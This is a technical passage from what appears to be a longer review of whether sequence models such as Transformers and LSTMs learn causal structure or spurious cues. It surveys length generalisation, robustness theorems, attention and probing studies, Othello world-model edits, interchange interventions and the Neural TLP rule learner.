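Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. One possible cause was the position code, which marks each event's place in the sequence for a Transformer, because longer sequences contain codes that the network has never processed. Liu, Ash and colleagues shifted the positions at random during training, so that every position in the test was familiar. This helped, but the network still made errors, so unfamiliar positions were only part of the problem. But a Transformer kept perfect accuracy on longer sequences when the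 researchers trained it to write down the state after every step and to favour recent positions.

The same thing could happen with hospital records. A ward that takes more blood samples per day produces denser records, and a network that had learned the right causes through something like counting might fail on them. Someone who saw only the drop in accuracy could easily conclude that the network had relied on a cue instead of the causes.

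### The cost of learning each length separately

The difference between the two kinds of network also appears when the test data are like the training data. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many training sequences each network needs. In their main task, the network adds up a list of numbers and gives the remainder after division by m, with m between 2 and 100. When m = 2, this is parity. In a second task, the network combines successive reorderings of five objects, so the order of the inputs matters.

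The experiments used maximum sequence lengths of 5, 10, 20 and 30. The goal was to find, for each maximum, the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task almost perfectly. The Transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one. The table shows the results for parity when the training data mixed sequences of all lengths up to the maximum.

| What training supplied | Network | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
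|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Transformer | 37 | 549 | not learned |
| | LSTM | 16 | 21 | 64 |
| Running totals, written after the whole sequence | Transformer | 36 | 198 | 744 |
| | LSTM | 45 | 692 | 13,400 |
| Running total alongside each number | Transformer | 27 | 313 | 2,000 |
| | LSTM | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Only 2,044 binary sequences have between 2 and 10 digits. Trained on final answers only, the Transformer needed more than a quarter of them, while the LSTM needed about 1%. With lengths up to 20, the Transformer failed even though the largest training set contained nearly all of the 2.1 million possible sequences. Training must have failed to find a solution within 250,000 steps, because a shortage of data can't explain that result.

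Liu, Ash and colleagues had more success with much longer sequences because their training data gave the state after every step, as in the last two rows of the table. A video clip with a single tag, such as "strike", is more like the data in the first two rows, where the Transformer does worst.

Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks reuse one step at every length, whereas Transformers learn each length more or less separately. To test this, they compared the data needed to learn each length alone with the data needed to learn all lengths together:

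$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}.$$

$N_n$ is the smallest sufficient training set for sequences of length n, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the smallest for all lengths up to L. If $\kappa$ is well above 1, training at one length helps with the others. For remainders after division by 5, the Transformer's $\kappa$ was about 1 or lower under every form of supervision. It fell to 0.28 when the Transformer had to write the running totals after the numbers, and in that case training on several lengths at once required more data than training a separate network for each. The LSTM's $\kappa$ was well above 1 when it was supervised with final answers only and when it was supervised with running totals alongside the numbers. This is indirect evidence about what happens inside the networks, but the reordering task gave the same pattern.

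The researchers also tested the networks on sequences twice as long as any in training. The Transformers were at or near chance in every setting. The LSTM was perfect on parity when trained with a running total alongside each number, but near chance when it had to write the totals after the whole sequence. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to memory, since in the second case the LSTM must hold the entire sequence in its hidden state before it answers. LSTMs trained with only final answers, on mixed lengths up to 5, 10 or 20, were perfect at double the length, but one trained on lengths up to 30 was at chance.

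These tasks contain no cues, because the numbers are random and each one affects the answer. Sequence length, the number of 1s, the form of the answer and the capacity of the memory were enough to cause all these failures.

### What success under every change would imply

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) contains the best-known theoretical result about success on changed data. It proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that receives information and aims to choose decisions that score well, so the term includes a network that classifies event sequences.

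The environment consists of variables that influence one another, and the agent may be able to observe only some of them. The agent's score, or utility, depends on its decision and on some of the variables. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The changes are local interventions, which alter one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or swapping its values around. A mixture carries out one such intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent is told which mixture applies and must decide without further training.

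The theorem has two conditions. First, the decision must not affect the variables that determine the utility, so the theorem covers forecasting a failure but not steering a robot. Second, there must be no single policy that is best for every distribution of the variables. For almost all tasks that meet both conditions, the optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph, and all the probabilities in it, for every variable upstream of the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as those in which a variable affects the spread of the utility but not its average.

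A second theorem covers agents that are good but not optimal, with regret that never exceeds $\delta$. Their decisions determine an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The model may omit weak causal links.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's best decision switches. For example, the two machines from the previous section produce identical logs, but if someone sets the lamp to green, the tank fills in 50% of runs on the machine with the hidden voltage and in 82% on the machine where the lamp's circuit controls the tank.

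Suppose an agent guesses whether the tank will be full, and earns two points for a correct "full" and one for a correct "empty". It should guess "full" whenever the chance of a full tank exceeds one third. Now an engineer announces that she will set the lamp to green with probability q and otherwise drain the tank. If p is the chance of a full tank after setting the lamp to green, the overall chance is qp. The best guess therefore switches from "empty" to "full" at

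$$q_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1}{3p}.$$

An agent with the right model of its machine switches at 0.67 for the hidden-voltage machine and at 0.41 for the other. Anyone who knows the scoring can calculate p from the switching point. A similar series of questions about a red lamp gives 50% for the first machine and 18% for the second. In the first machine the colour makes no difference, so the lamp doesn't affect the tank. The general proof repeats this for each variable while interventions hold the others fixed. It starts with the variables that directly determine the utility and works back through their causes.

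The theorem gives no method for acquiring such an ability. An agent trained only on the log the two machines share couldn't get the switching points right for both. Richens and Everitt conclude more generally that adapting to such changes involves causal discovery, which needs either interventional data or extra assumptions.

The example also shows why passing one shifted test set implies little. If the lamp is always green in the test, the best guess is "full" for both machines, because 50% and 82% are both above a third. An agent with the wrong model therefore gets a perfect score for its decisions. A single test shows only whether a probability is above or below a threshold, whereas the proof needs many mixtures to find the exact probability. The proof also needs interventions on every relevant variable, including any that the agent never observes, such as the voltage.

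### Extensions and objections

Later work has relaxed several of these conditions. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in a factory. It is still important that the best policy changes. As they explain in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), an agent that is optimal in one environment needs no causal knowledge to stay optimal under any shift that leaves the best policy unchanged.

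*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a companion result about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment, rather than one goal in many environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends that result to agents that choose partly at random and observe only part of their environment.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the requirement of low regret in every case to low regret on average. In its tests, an agent bets on whether an action, tried n times in the same situation, will have a certain result at most k times or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches its bet gives an estimate of that result's probability, much as the switching point does for the tank. The estimate becomes more precise as n grows, but with n = 1 an agent can do well without an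 accurate model. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent tracks a distinction its tasks never test. An agent could therefore do well on many tests without knowing what the lamp does, if none of them involved the lamp.

An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, raises two objections to the original theorem. The first is that the agent receives a description of the intervention, whereas a real agent has to detect changes through its senses. Richens and Everitt had anticipated this objection, and argue that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies the harder case, where the agent has only its own history and must remember the relevant information.

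The second objection is stronger. The theorem shows that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but not that the agent contains such a model as a separate part and consults it. As with Wang and colleagues' theorem about forecasts, even perfect behaviour would not show how the network organises its hidden state.

### Which changes are informative

A practical test can distinguish between competing explanations only if they predict different results. In the tank example with clean records, the tank usually fills if the valve opens before the pump starts, and a lamp shows that order correctly in 95% of runs. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for three networks. One uses the order and can recover it from logs of any length, one uses the order but can recover it only from logs of familiar length, and one uses the lamp.

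| Test | Order, any length | Order, familiar lengths only | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 90 | 90 | 86 |
| Lamp set by tossing a coin | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Lamp wired backwards | 90 | 90 | 14 |
| Much longer logs | 90 | 50 | 86 |
| Much longer logs, lamp set by tossing a coin | 90 | 50 | 50 |

On the longer logs, the network that uses the lamp passes, while one of the two that use the real cause fails. If the lamp is also random in the longer logs, a score of 50% could mean that the network relies on the lamp or that it can't handle the extra length. So a failure points to a spurious regularity only if the shift keeps the causal mechanism the same and breaks a cue that the researcher can name. Length, positions and event density should stay the same, or a second test should change them while the lamp still predicts the outcome.

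Reversing a cue is more informative than randomising it, because unfamiliar data usually push a network's performance towards chance, while a reversed cue can push it well below. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added an artificial correlation to clinical data and flipped it in the test environment. When the correlation was extreme, networks with ordinary training relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Methods designed to generalise across environments did somewhat better, but still much worse than a network trained on data without the artificial correlation.

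Success is informative only if the rival explanation predicts failure. The orbit network's accurate forecasts were not evidence that it had learned Newton's law, because fitting an ellipse would have produced them too. Similarly, Samel and colleagues' video experiment used a shift that changes only how often each label occurs. Such a shift can leave each cue as closely tied to its label as before, so a model that relies on those cues could still succeed.

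Across many popular benchmarks, networks that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data, and ordinary training often does best of all. If spurious correlations did serious harm on these benchmarks, networks that exploit them should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on shifted data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the discrepancy to the benchmarks, which lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a condition under which a benchmark does test for causal features: the non-causal correlations must be reversed in the test data, or become much weaker relative to the noise.

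Averages can also hide the harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the link between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can come from pooling very different examples. They developed a method that searches the pooled test data for subsets where the link does not hold. A neural network used in hospitals might therefore score well overall at a new hospital while a misleading cue causes errors for one group of patients.

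*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is the largest direct comparison of causal and non-causal inputs. Nastl and Hardt selected the features with a causal influence on the outcome in 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models that used only the causal ones, in both familiar and new domains. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between domains.

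*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the assumptions behind causal generalisation did not hold in these data. The non-causal features remained useful because they were stable across the domains, while the relation between several causal features and the outcome changed. This is a convincing defence of the theory, which predicts an advantage only where the mechanism stays the same and the non-causal cues change. It also means that the tests couldn't identify which models relied on causes, because non-causal cues still predicted the outcome and a model that used causes could fail when the mechanism changed.

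*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) quotes researchers who define spurious correlations as those that hold in training data but not in test data. By that definition, any regularity that doesn't hold in the test data is spurious, even if it reflects a real cause whose effect differs between two hospitals. Failure on the test data is therefore not separate evidence that the network ignored the causes.

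Under many shifts in the data, a model with the correct causal graph performs no differently from one without it. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without the graph built in, trained on matched data from simulated worlds. When the models could observe everything, their errors on shifted data were the same. The graph also made no difference when only the agents' policy changed, and it helped most when the joint state of the world shifted.

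## What attention, probes and changes to the hidden state show

Even perfect predictions don't show how a network produces them, so researchers also examine the network itself. They can look at its attention weights, train a second model to extract information from its hidden state, or change the hidden state and measure how the prediction changes. Changing the hidden state gives the strongest evidence because it is an experiment, though on the network rather than on the world.

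### Attention weights

Attention weights once looked like a ready-made explanation of a network's predictions, because the network computes them anyway. In 2016 Edward Choi and others built RETAIN, a network for medical records, to use the weights this way. It reads a patient's visits from the latest to the earliest, and computes weights for the visits and for the entries within each visit. A doctor can see how much each past diagnosis or drug contributed to a predicted risk of heart failure.

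In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the general idea that attention weights explain a model's predictions. They tested networks that classify text and found that the weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting a word. For many texts, they also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith often had to set many of the largest weights to zero before the network's decision changed.

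Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, so no trained network would have produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention. The alternative weights were generally less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

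An event with a large attention weight can still contribute little, partly because attention multiplies each weight by that event's value. In the baseball example, the weights were 0.2 for the pitch and 0.7 for the swing. If the values are 2 for the pitch and 0.1 for the swing, the pitch contributes 0.4 and the swing only 0.07. Deep layers also mix information from many events, so a large weight on the swing may reflect information from the pitch.

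In simulations by Wang and colleagues, graphs extracted from attention were much more accurate for one-layer Transformers than for deep ones, and agreed better with the team's gradient-based readout. Attention in deep Transformers revealed little about the causal structure. But with the gradient-based readout, deep Transformers did better than one-layer ones on nonlinear data and long delays, so the networks with the most readable attention weren't the ones that had learned the most.

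### Reading the hidden state with a probe

Probe is another name for a decoder, such as those that Butkus and Kriegeskorte used to find causal models inside a network. To find out whether a network's state contains the order of valve and pump in the tank example, a researcher runs the network on thousands of logs, records the final hidden state h for each, and labels it with the true order. She then fits a linear formula:

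$$P(\text{valve first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here w is a row of weights and b is a constant. Training the probe changes only these numbers, not the network. If the formula is usually right on new logs, a weighted sum is enough to extract the order from the state.

The best-known probing study is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained an eight-layer Transformer on 20 million random Othello games, each written only as a list of moves. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all games.

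Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the worry that such a probe might have computed the board itself rather than read it from the network. The probe can't have done all of the computation, because the same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained network.

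Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed the worry by changing the labels. They labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, and a linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Colour is harder to classify because the current player's discs are black on odd moves and white on even ones. The probe would have to combine whose disc it is with whether the move is odd or even, and it can't do that with a weighted sum.

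A high score can still be misleading if the fact is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. The useful quantity is then

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

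When a cue accompanies a cause, a probe can score well even if the network stored only the cue. If a network stored only the colour of the lamp, a probe could still identify the order of valve and pump correctly in 95% of ordinary runs. If the log is accurate, the baseline is therefore 95% and the maximum is 100%, so a probe that scores 96% has covered only a fifth of the gap. Testing the probe on runs where someone sets the lamp by tossing a coin would lower the baseline to 50%.

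Garg also shows that a probe score can fall on changed data even if the network represents the data as well as before. He trained Transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, which requires inferring how much the true effect varies between them. When the studies became noisier relative to that variation, the probe's R² for a key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so U rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. The data contained less information about the quantity, and the network extracted about the same share of it as before.

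A probe can show that a network's hidden state contains certain information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a network that identifies strikes by the umpire's arm may still carry information about the swing because the swing was in its input. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes that accurately separated legal from illegal Othello moves and distinguished three ways of breaking the rules, such as playing on an occupied square. They leave open whether changing the hidden state along the directions the probes found would make the network play an illegal move.

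Cao and colleagues also cite work by Keyon Vafa and others on an Othello network trained on championship games. The network predicts a move after one opening but not after another opening that leads to the same board. Li and colleagues could read about 90% of the squares from a network trained on such games. So being able to read the board from a network does not guarantee that it makes the same predictions for identical boards.

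### Copying part of one state into another

An interchange intervention directly tests whether a network uses the information in its hidden state to make predictions. A researcher runs the network on two sequences, copies part of the hidden state from one run into the other, and checks whether the prediction changes as a proposed rule requires.

For example, a network might receive four letters and answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The answer for AABC is "no" because only the first pair matches, and the answer for DEFF is "no" because only the second does. A researcher then copies, from the DEFF run into the AABC run, the part of the hidden state that she believes stores whether the first pair matches. If she is right, the network should treat both pairs as not matching and answer "yes". Copying a finished answer couldn't produce this result, because both original answers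 were "no".

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of sequence pairs for which the network and the rule agree after the same swap:

$$f_{\text{network}}\big(x,\; h_S \leftarrow h_S(x')\big) = f_{\text{rule}}\big(x,\; v \leftarrow v(x')\big).$$

Here x is the sequence that receives the copy, x′ is the one that supplies it, $h_S$ is the chosen part of the hidden state, and v is the matching variable in the rule. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind such tests, partly to guard against "just-so" stories about what networks do.

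When a cue is present, it matters which run the hidden state is copied from. Suppose the run that receives the copied part has the valve first and a green lamp, and the network predicts a 90% chance of a full tank. The most useful run to copy from is one in which the pump started first but the lamp was still green. If the copied part holds the order, the prediction should fall to 10%, and if it holds the lamp's colour, the prediction should stay the same. Copying from a pump-first run with a red lamp would lower the prediction in both cases, so it could not show which one the copied part holds.

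### Editing the Othello board

The Othello researchers used a close relative of this method. Instead of copying a state from another game, they edited the state until the probe read a different board, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the new board. Li and colleagues made the edits by gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues only needed to add a vector,

$$h' = h + \alpha\, p,$$

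where p is the probe's direction for, say, "this disc is mine" and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The table gives the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed.

| Change to one square | Edited by | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state, board reachable by legal play | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
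| New state, board unreachable by legal play | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Disc changes sides | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Disc disappears | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The most convincing evidence comes from boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach. The network can't have learned the right answers for these boards from its training games, so it must apply something like the rules of Othello to whatever board its state encodes.

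A single edit often doesn't last. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the edit restored the original disc, because later layers also draw on information that the edit hasn't touched. Their best results came from repeating the edit in five successive layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that an edit in one layer still has some effect, and suggests that several layers build the board and use it at the same time. An edit may therefore fail because it was too small or too early, even if the network does use the fact.

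Even when an edit succeeds, the network may also have another way to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty and most are legal moves, a network may not need the whole board. Yet edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task.

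*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) extended the edits to networks trained on two games with different rules, so that the same moves could produce different boards. Edits to one game's board worked almost as well with the other game's probe as with its own, even for a pair of games whose probe directions were only moderately similar (0.67, where 1 means identical). In another pair, the second game was Othello with scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions looked unrelated at first (0.03), but a rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. Comparing probe directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the effects of edits made with the probes.

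The same team found activity in the middle layers that identified which game was being played. Changing this activity switched which game's rules the network applied to an opening that was legal in both. This goes further than the board edits because it changes the rules the network follows as well as the facts it applies them to.

### Four criteria from a weight on a spring

Othello has one obvious thing to look for, but in other tasks several methods would often give the same prediction, and each would leave different traces. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, studied this problem with a weight bouncing on a spring. They trained small Transformers on the weight's position x and velocity v, recorded at regular intervals, to predict the next pair.

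If there is no friction, an exact method is to multiply the latest pair by a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{n+1} \\ v_{n+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \omega\Delta t & \tfrac{1}{\omega}\sin \omega\Delta t \\ -\omega \sin \omega\Delta t & \cos \omega\Delta t \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_n \\ v_n \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $\omega$ sets how fast the weight bounces and $\Delta t$ is the time between measurements. This is called the matrix exponential method. The network never receives the matrix, so it would have to infer it from earlier measurements. Kantamneni and colleagues call such a quantity an intermediate. They compared this method with two approximations, a Taylor expansion and a linear multistep method, which have intermediates of their own. They used four criteria to decide whether a network uses a method:

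1. A probe can read the intermediate from the hidden state.
2. Networks that represent the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate accounts for most of the variation in some hidden state.
4. Changing the hidden state to fit a different value of the intermediate changes the prediction as the method requires.

They describe the third criterion as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong. The third is better seen as another correlation, since it doesn't involve changing the state, but it does rule out the possibility that the fact is stored in an insignificant part of the state.

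| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential | Matrix exponential, with friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Correlation with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Share of networks with a successful intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 | not given |

Probes can read all three intermediates, so a researcher who had tested only the Taylor expansion might have concluded that the networks use it. Kantamneni and colleagues then built artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone. Probes found the other two intermediates in these about as well as in the real networks, which suggests that those two are by-products and that a quantity can be readable without playing any part in the computation.

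The 0.72 means that in 18 of 25 networks, the researchers could replace a hidden state with one reconstructed from the matrix and still get better predictions than guessing the average, which is a low bar. They also altered the time step used to build the matrix, and the predictions followed the altered value best for the matrix exponential. The evidence is much weaker with friction, and the researchers are cautious about how far the finding generalises.

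Their warm-up task also shows how often interventions fail. The networks had to infer a number w from examples of y = wx, and the researchers tried to set w to 0.5 inside each of 25 networks. The change worked fully in four, partly in five and not at all in 16. Some of the failures may have been in networks that never computed w. Given one example $(x_1, y_1)$ and a new $x_2$, a network can compute $w = y_1/x_1$ and multiply it by $x_2$, or it can get the same answer without w by computing $x_2/x_1$ and multiplying it by $y_1$.

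### When almost any rule fits

In an interchange intervention, researchers must choose which part of the state to copy. A single fact is usually spread over many neurons, so they first transform the state with a reversible map, swap some of the resulting numbers, and transform it back. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that restriction.

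They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map makes the two match perfectly. The main condition is that every different input produces a different hidden state. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from the state, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and produce a state that makes the network give that output. The map does the computing, much as a powerful probe might compute the Othello board.

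The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues ran the letter-pair task with short rows of numbers in place of letters, and complicated maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy on untrained networks. In another task, a language model had to name the person who receives something in a sentence about two people, and the maps reached 100% on untrained models. Even a perfect score is therefore not evidence of what a model has learned unless the researcher limits how complicated the map can be.

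Sutter and colleagues qualify this result. The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, which they compare to extreme overfitting. When they trained the maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with other names, accuracy was low. Linear maps gave more plausible results, matching the algorithm well only after the model had learned the task. But the team found no formal reason to prefer linear maps, and even these sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. A linear map will also miss any fact that a network stores nonlinearly.

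Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a different problem, which doesn't depend on complicated maps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The pump with one button is an example, since after two seconds it is running if someone pressed the button in exactly one of them. A network could compute "exclusive or" as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

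The network was small enough to check every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. The researchers found 85 circuits that each did the whole task perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also searched in the reverse order, starting with two candidate formulas and looking for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, with some for each formula.

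As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on more logic tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations but didn't leave just one. These are toy networks, and large ones may behave differently. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

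One reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct a fault. Having several explanations is also less of a problem for the question about causes than it might seem from the numbers, because that question requires less detail. Both formulas for "exclusive or" use the same two button presses, and someone who wants to know whether a network relies on the order or the lamp can ignore which gates it uses. The problem is serious only if a rule about the order and a rule about the lamp both match the network perfectly.

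Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for those who want a unique explanation. An explanation should account for the whole network, and anything it leaves out should be shown to make no difference. For the tank, this would mean copying everything except the supposed order from another run and checking that the prediction stays the same. Simplicity alone doesn't help much, since many of the competing explanations were about equally simple.

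The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest further restrictions. The researcher should choose a simple map before seeing the results, fit it on some sequences and test it on others that differ in more than minor details. The same procedure should fail on an untrained network, and on a rule that the network is known not to follow. A match that passes these tests is informative because it could easily have failed. A poor match is harder to interpret, since the network may store the right variable in a form that the simple map can't recover.

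### A faithful explanation of a network that uses a cue

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still describe a network that relies on a cue. Suppose a network predicts a full tank from the colour of the lamp. Copying that colour from another run into the hidden state will change the prediction as the explanation requires, but studying the hidden state would not show how the lamp is wired.

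The rules of Othello determine which squares make a move legal, so the researchers could check the network's predictions after the edit against those rules. Hospital records have no such rules, so even proof that a network's forecast of survival depends on the hour of a blood test would not show whether the hour itself affects the patient.

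## The experiment that compared an LSTM with a temporal rule learner

When researchers generate synthetic data, they know exactly which rules produced the labels, which they don't know for hospital records. Samel and colleagues used synthetic data to compare an LSTM with Neural Temporal Logic Programming (Neural TLP), a system they built to learn temporal rules. The LSTM predicted the labels better, but they could recover almost none of the rules from it. They inferred that LSTMs are more likely to pick up "spurious signals". That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because the two systems were tested differently and Neural TLP was designed to learn rules of the same form as those that produced the labels.

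### How Neural TLP finds a rule

Neural TLP takes the output of an event detector as input. For each object and each type of atomic event, the detector gives a score between 0 and 1 at each time step for how likely the event is to be happening. During training, Neural TLP also receives labels for the composite events in each clip, such as "strike", but the labels don't include the events' times or the rules that define them.

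Detectors make mistakes, so a learned filter first replaces each score with a weighted sum of its neighbours. This smooths out brief false detections and can shorten the timeline. Neural TLP then multiplies each score by the number of its time step, so that later events get larger values. Suppose that in a clip of a strike, the smoothed score is 0.8 while an event is happening and 0 otherwise:

| Event | Steps with a score of 0.8 | Score times step | Start | End |
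|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 2, 3, 4 | 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Swing | 6, 7, 8 | 4.8, 5.6, 6.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Miss | 10, 11, 12 | 8.0, 8.8, 9.6 | 8.0 | 9.6 |

The end of an event is the largest value in its row, and the start is the smallest value above a noise threshold $\varepsilon$. To skip the noise, Neural TLP adds a large number to every value below the threshold before it takes the minimum:

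$$\mathbf m = (\max(\mathbf t) + \varepsilon)\cdot \mathbf 1[\mathbf t < \varepsilon], \qquad \text{start} = \min(\mathbf t + \mathbf m) - \min(\mathbf m), \qquad \text{end} = \max(\mathbf t).$$

Here $\mathbf t$ is the row of values, and $\mathbf 1[\mathbf t < \varepsilon]$ is 1 for each value below the threshold and 0 for the rest. Subtracting $\min(\mathbf m)$ matters only when the event never occurs. The start and end are then both close to zero.

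These starts and ends mix time with the detector's confidence score, so they aren't true times. An event with a score of 1.0 at step 7 gets the value 7.0, while one with a score of 0.7 at step 9 gets 6.3, so the later event appears to come first. The learned filter can correct this if the detector always gives one type of event lower scores, but not if the scores vary from clip to clip.

Neural TLP next computes three scores for every pair of events u and v:

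$$\begin{aligned}
\text{before}(u,v) &= v_{\text{start}} - u_{\text{end}},\\
\text{after}(u,v) &= u_{\text{start}} - v_{\text{end}},\\
\text{during}(u,v) &= \min(v_{\text{end}} - u_{\text{start}},\; u_{\text{end}} - v_{\text{start}}).
\end{aligned}$$

"During" covers any overlap between the two events. Exactly one of the three scores is positive unless the intervals just touch. For the pitch and the swing, "before" is 4.8 − 3.2 = 1.6, "during" is −1.6 and "after" is −4.8. A softmax then normalises these scores, using a shift and a scale learned in training. With a shift of 0 and a scale of 1, the scores become 0.96 for "before", 0.04 for "during" and less than 0.01 for "after". The swing and the miss give the same numbers. Neural TLP also caps each number at the length of the shorter interval, which brings all three close to zero if one of the events never happened.

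In the first stage of training, a single layer of weights predicts every label from the table of relations, and a penalty pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. For "strike", the relations "pitch before swing" and "swing before miss" should end up with large weights. But the weights alone don't settle how many relations belong in the rule. In the second stage, Neural TLP therefore takes a shortlist of the relations with the largest weights for each label, lists their combinations up to a maximum size, and learns how much weight each combination deserves. The combination with the most weight becomes the rule:

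$$\text{before(pitch, swing)} \wedge \text{before(swing, miss)} \rightarrow \text{strike}.$$

The shortlist keeps the search manageable. The video test described below has 301 distinct relations, which gives about 335 million possible sets of four, but a shortlist of 25 leaves only 12,650. But Neural TLP can't find a rule that includes a relation left off the shortlist.

The symbol ∧ means "and", but Neural TLP's training formula is looser because it adds the scores of the relations in a combination. The correct pair gets 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92 for the strike. If the batter hits the ball instead, there is no miss, but the pair still gets 0.96. Multiplying the scores would bring the result close to zero, as a strict "and" requires.

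### The video test

The data came from *CATER* (Girdhar and Ramanan, 2019), a set of 5,500 short generated videos designed so that a network couldn't label them from the scenery, as it might recognise swimming from a pool. The videos show cubes, spheres, cylinders, cones and a golden object called the snitch on a plain table. The objects can rotate, slide or move through the air to a new place, and a cone can also cover another object. Pairing each shape with the movements it can make gives 14 atomic events, such as "a cone slides". Each video is divided into ten slots, each with up to two randomly chosen movements.

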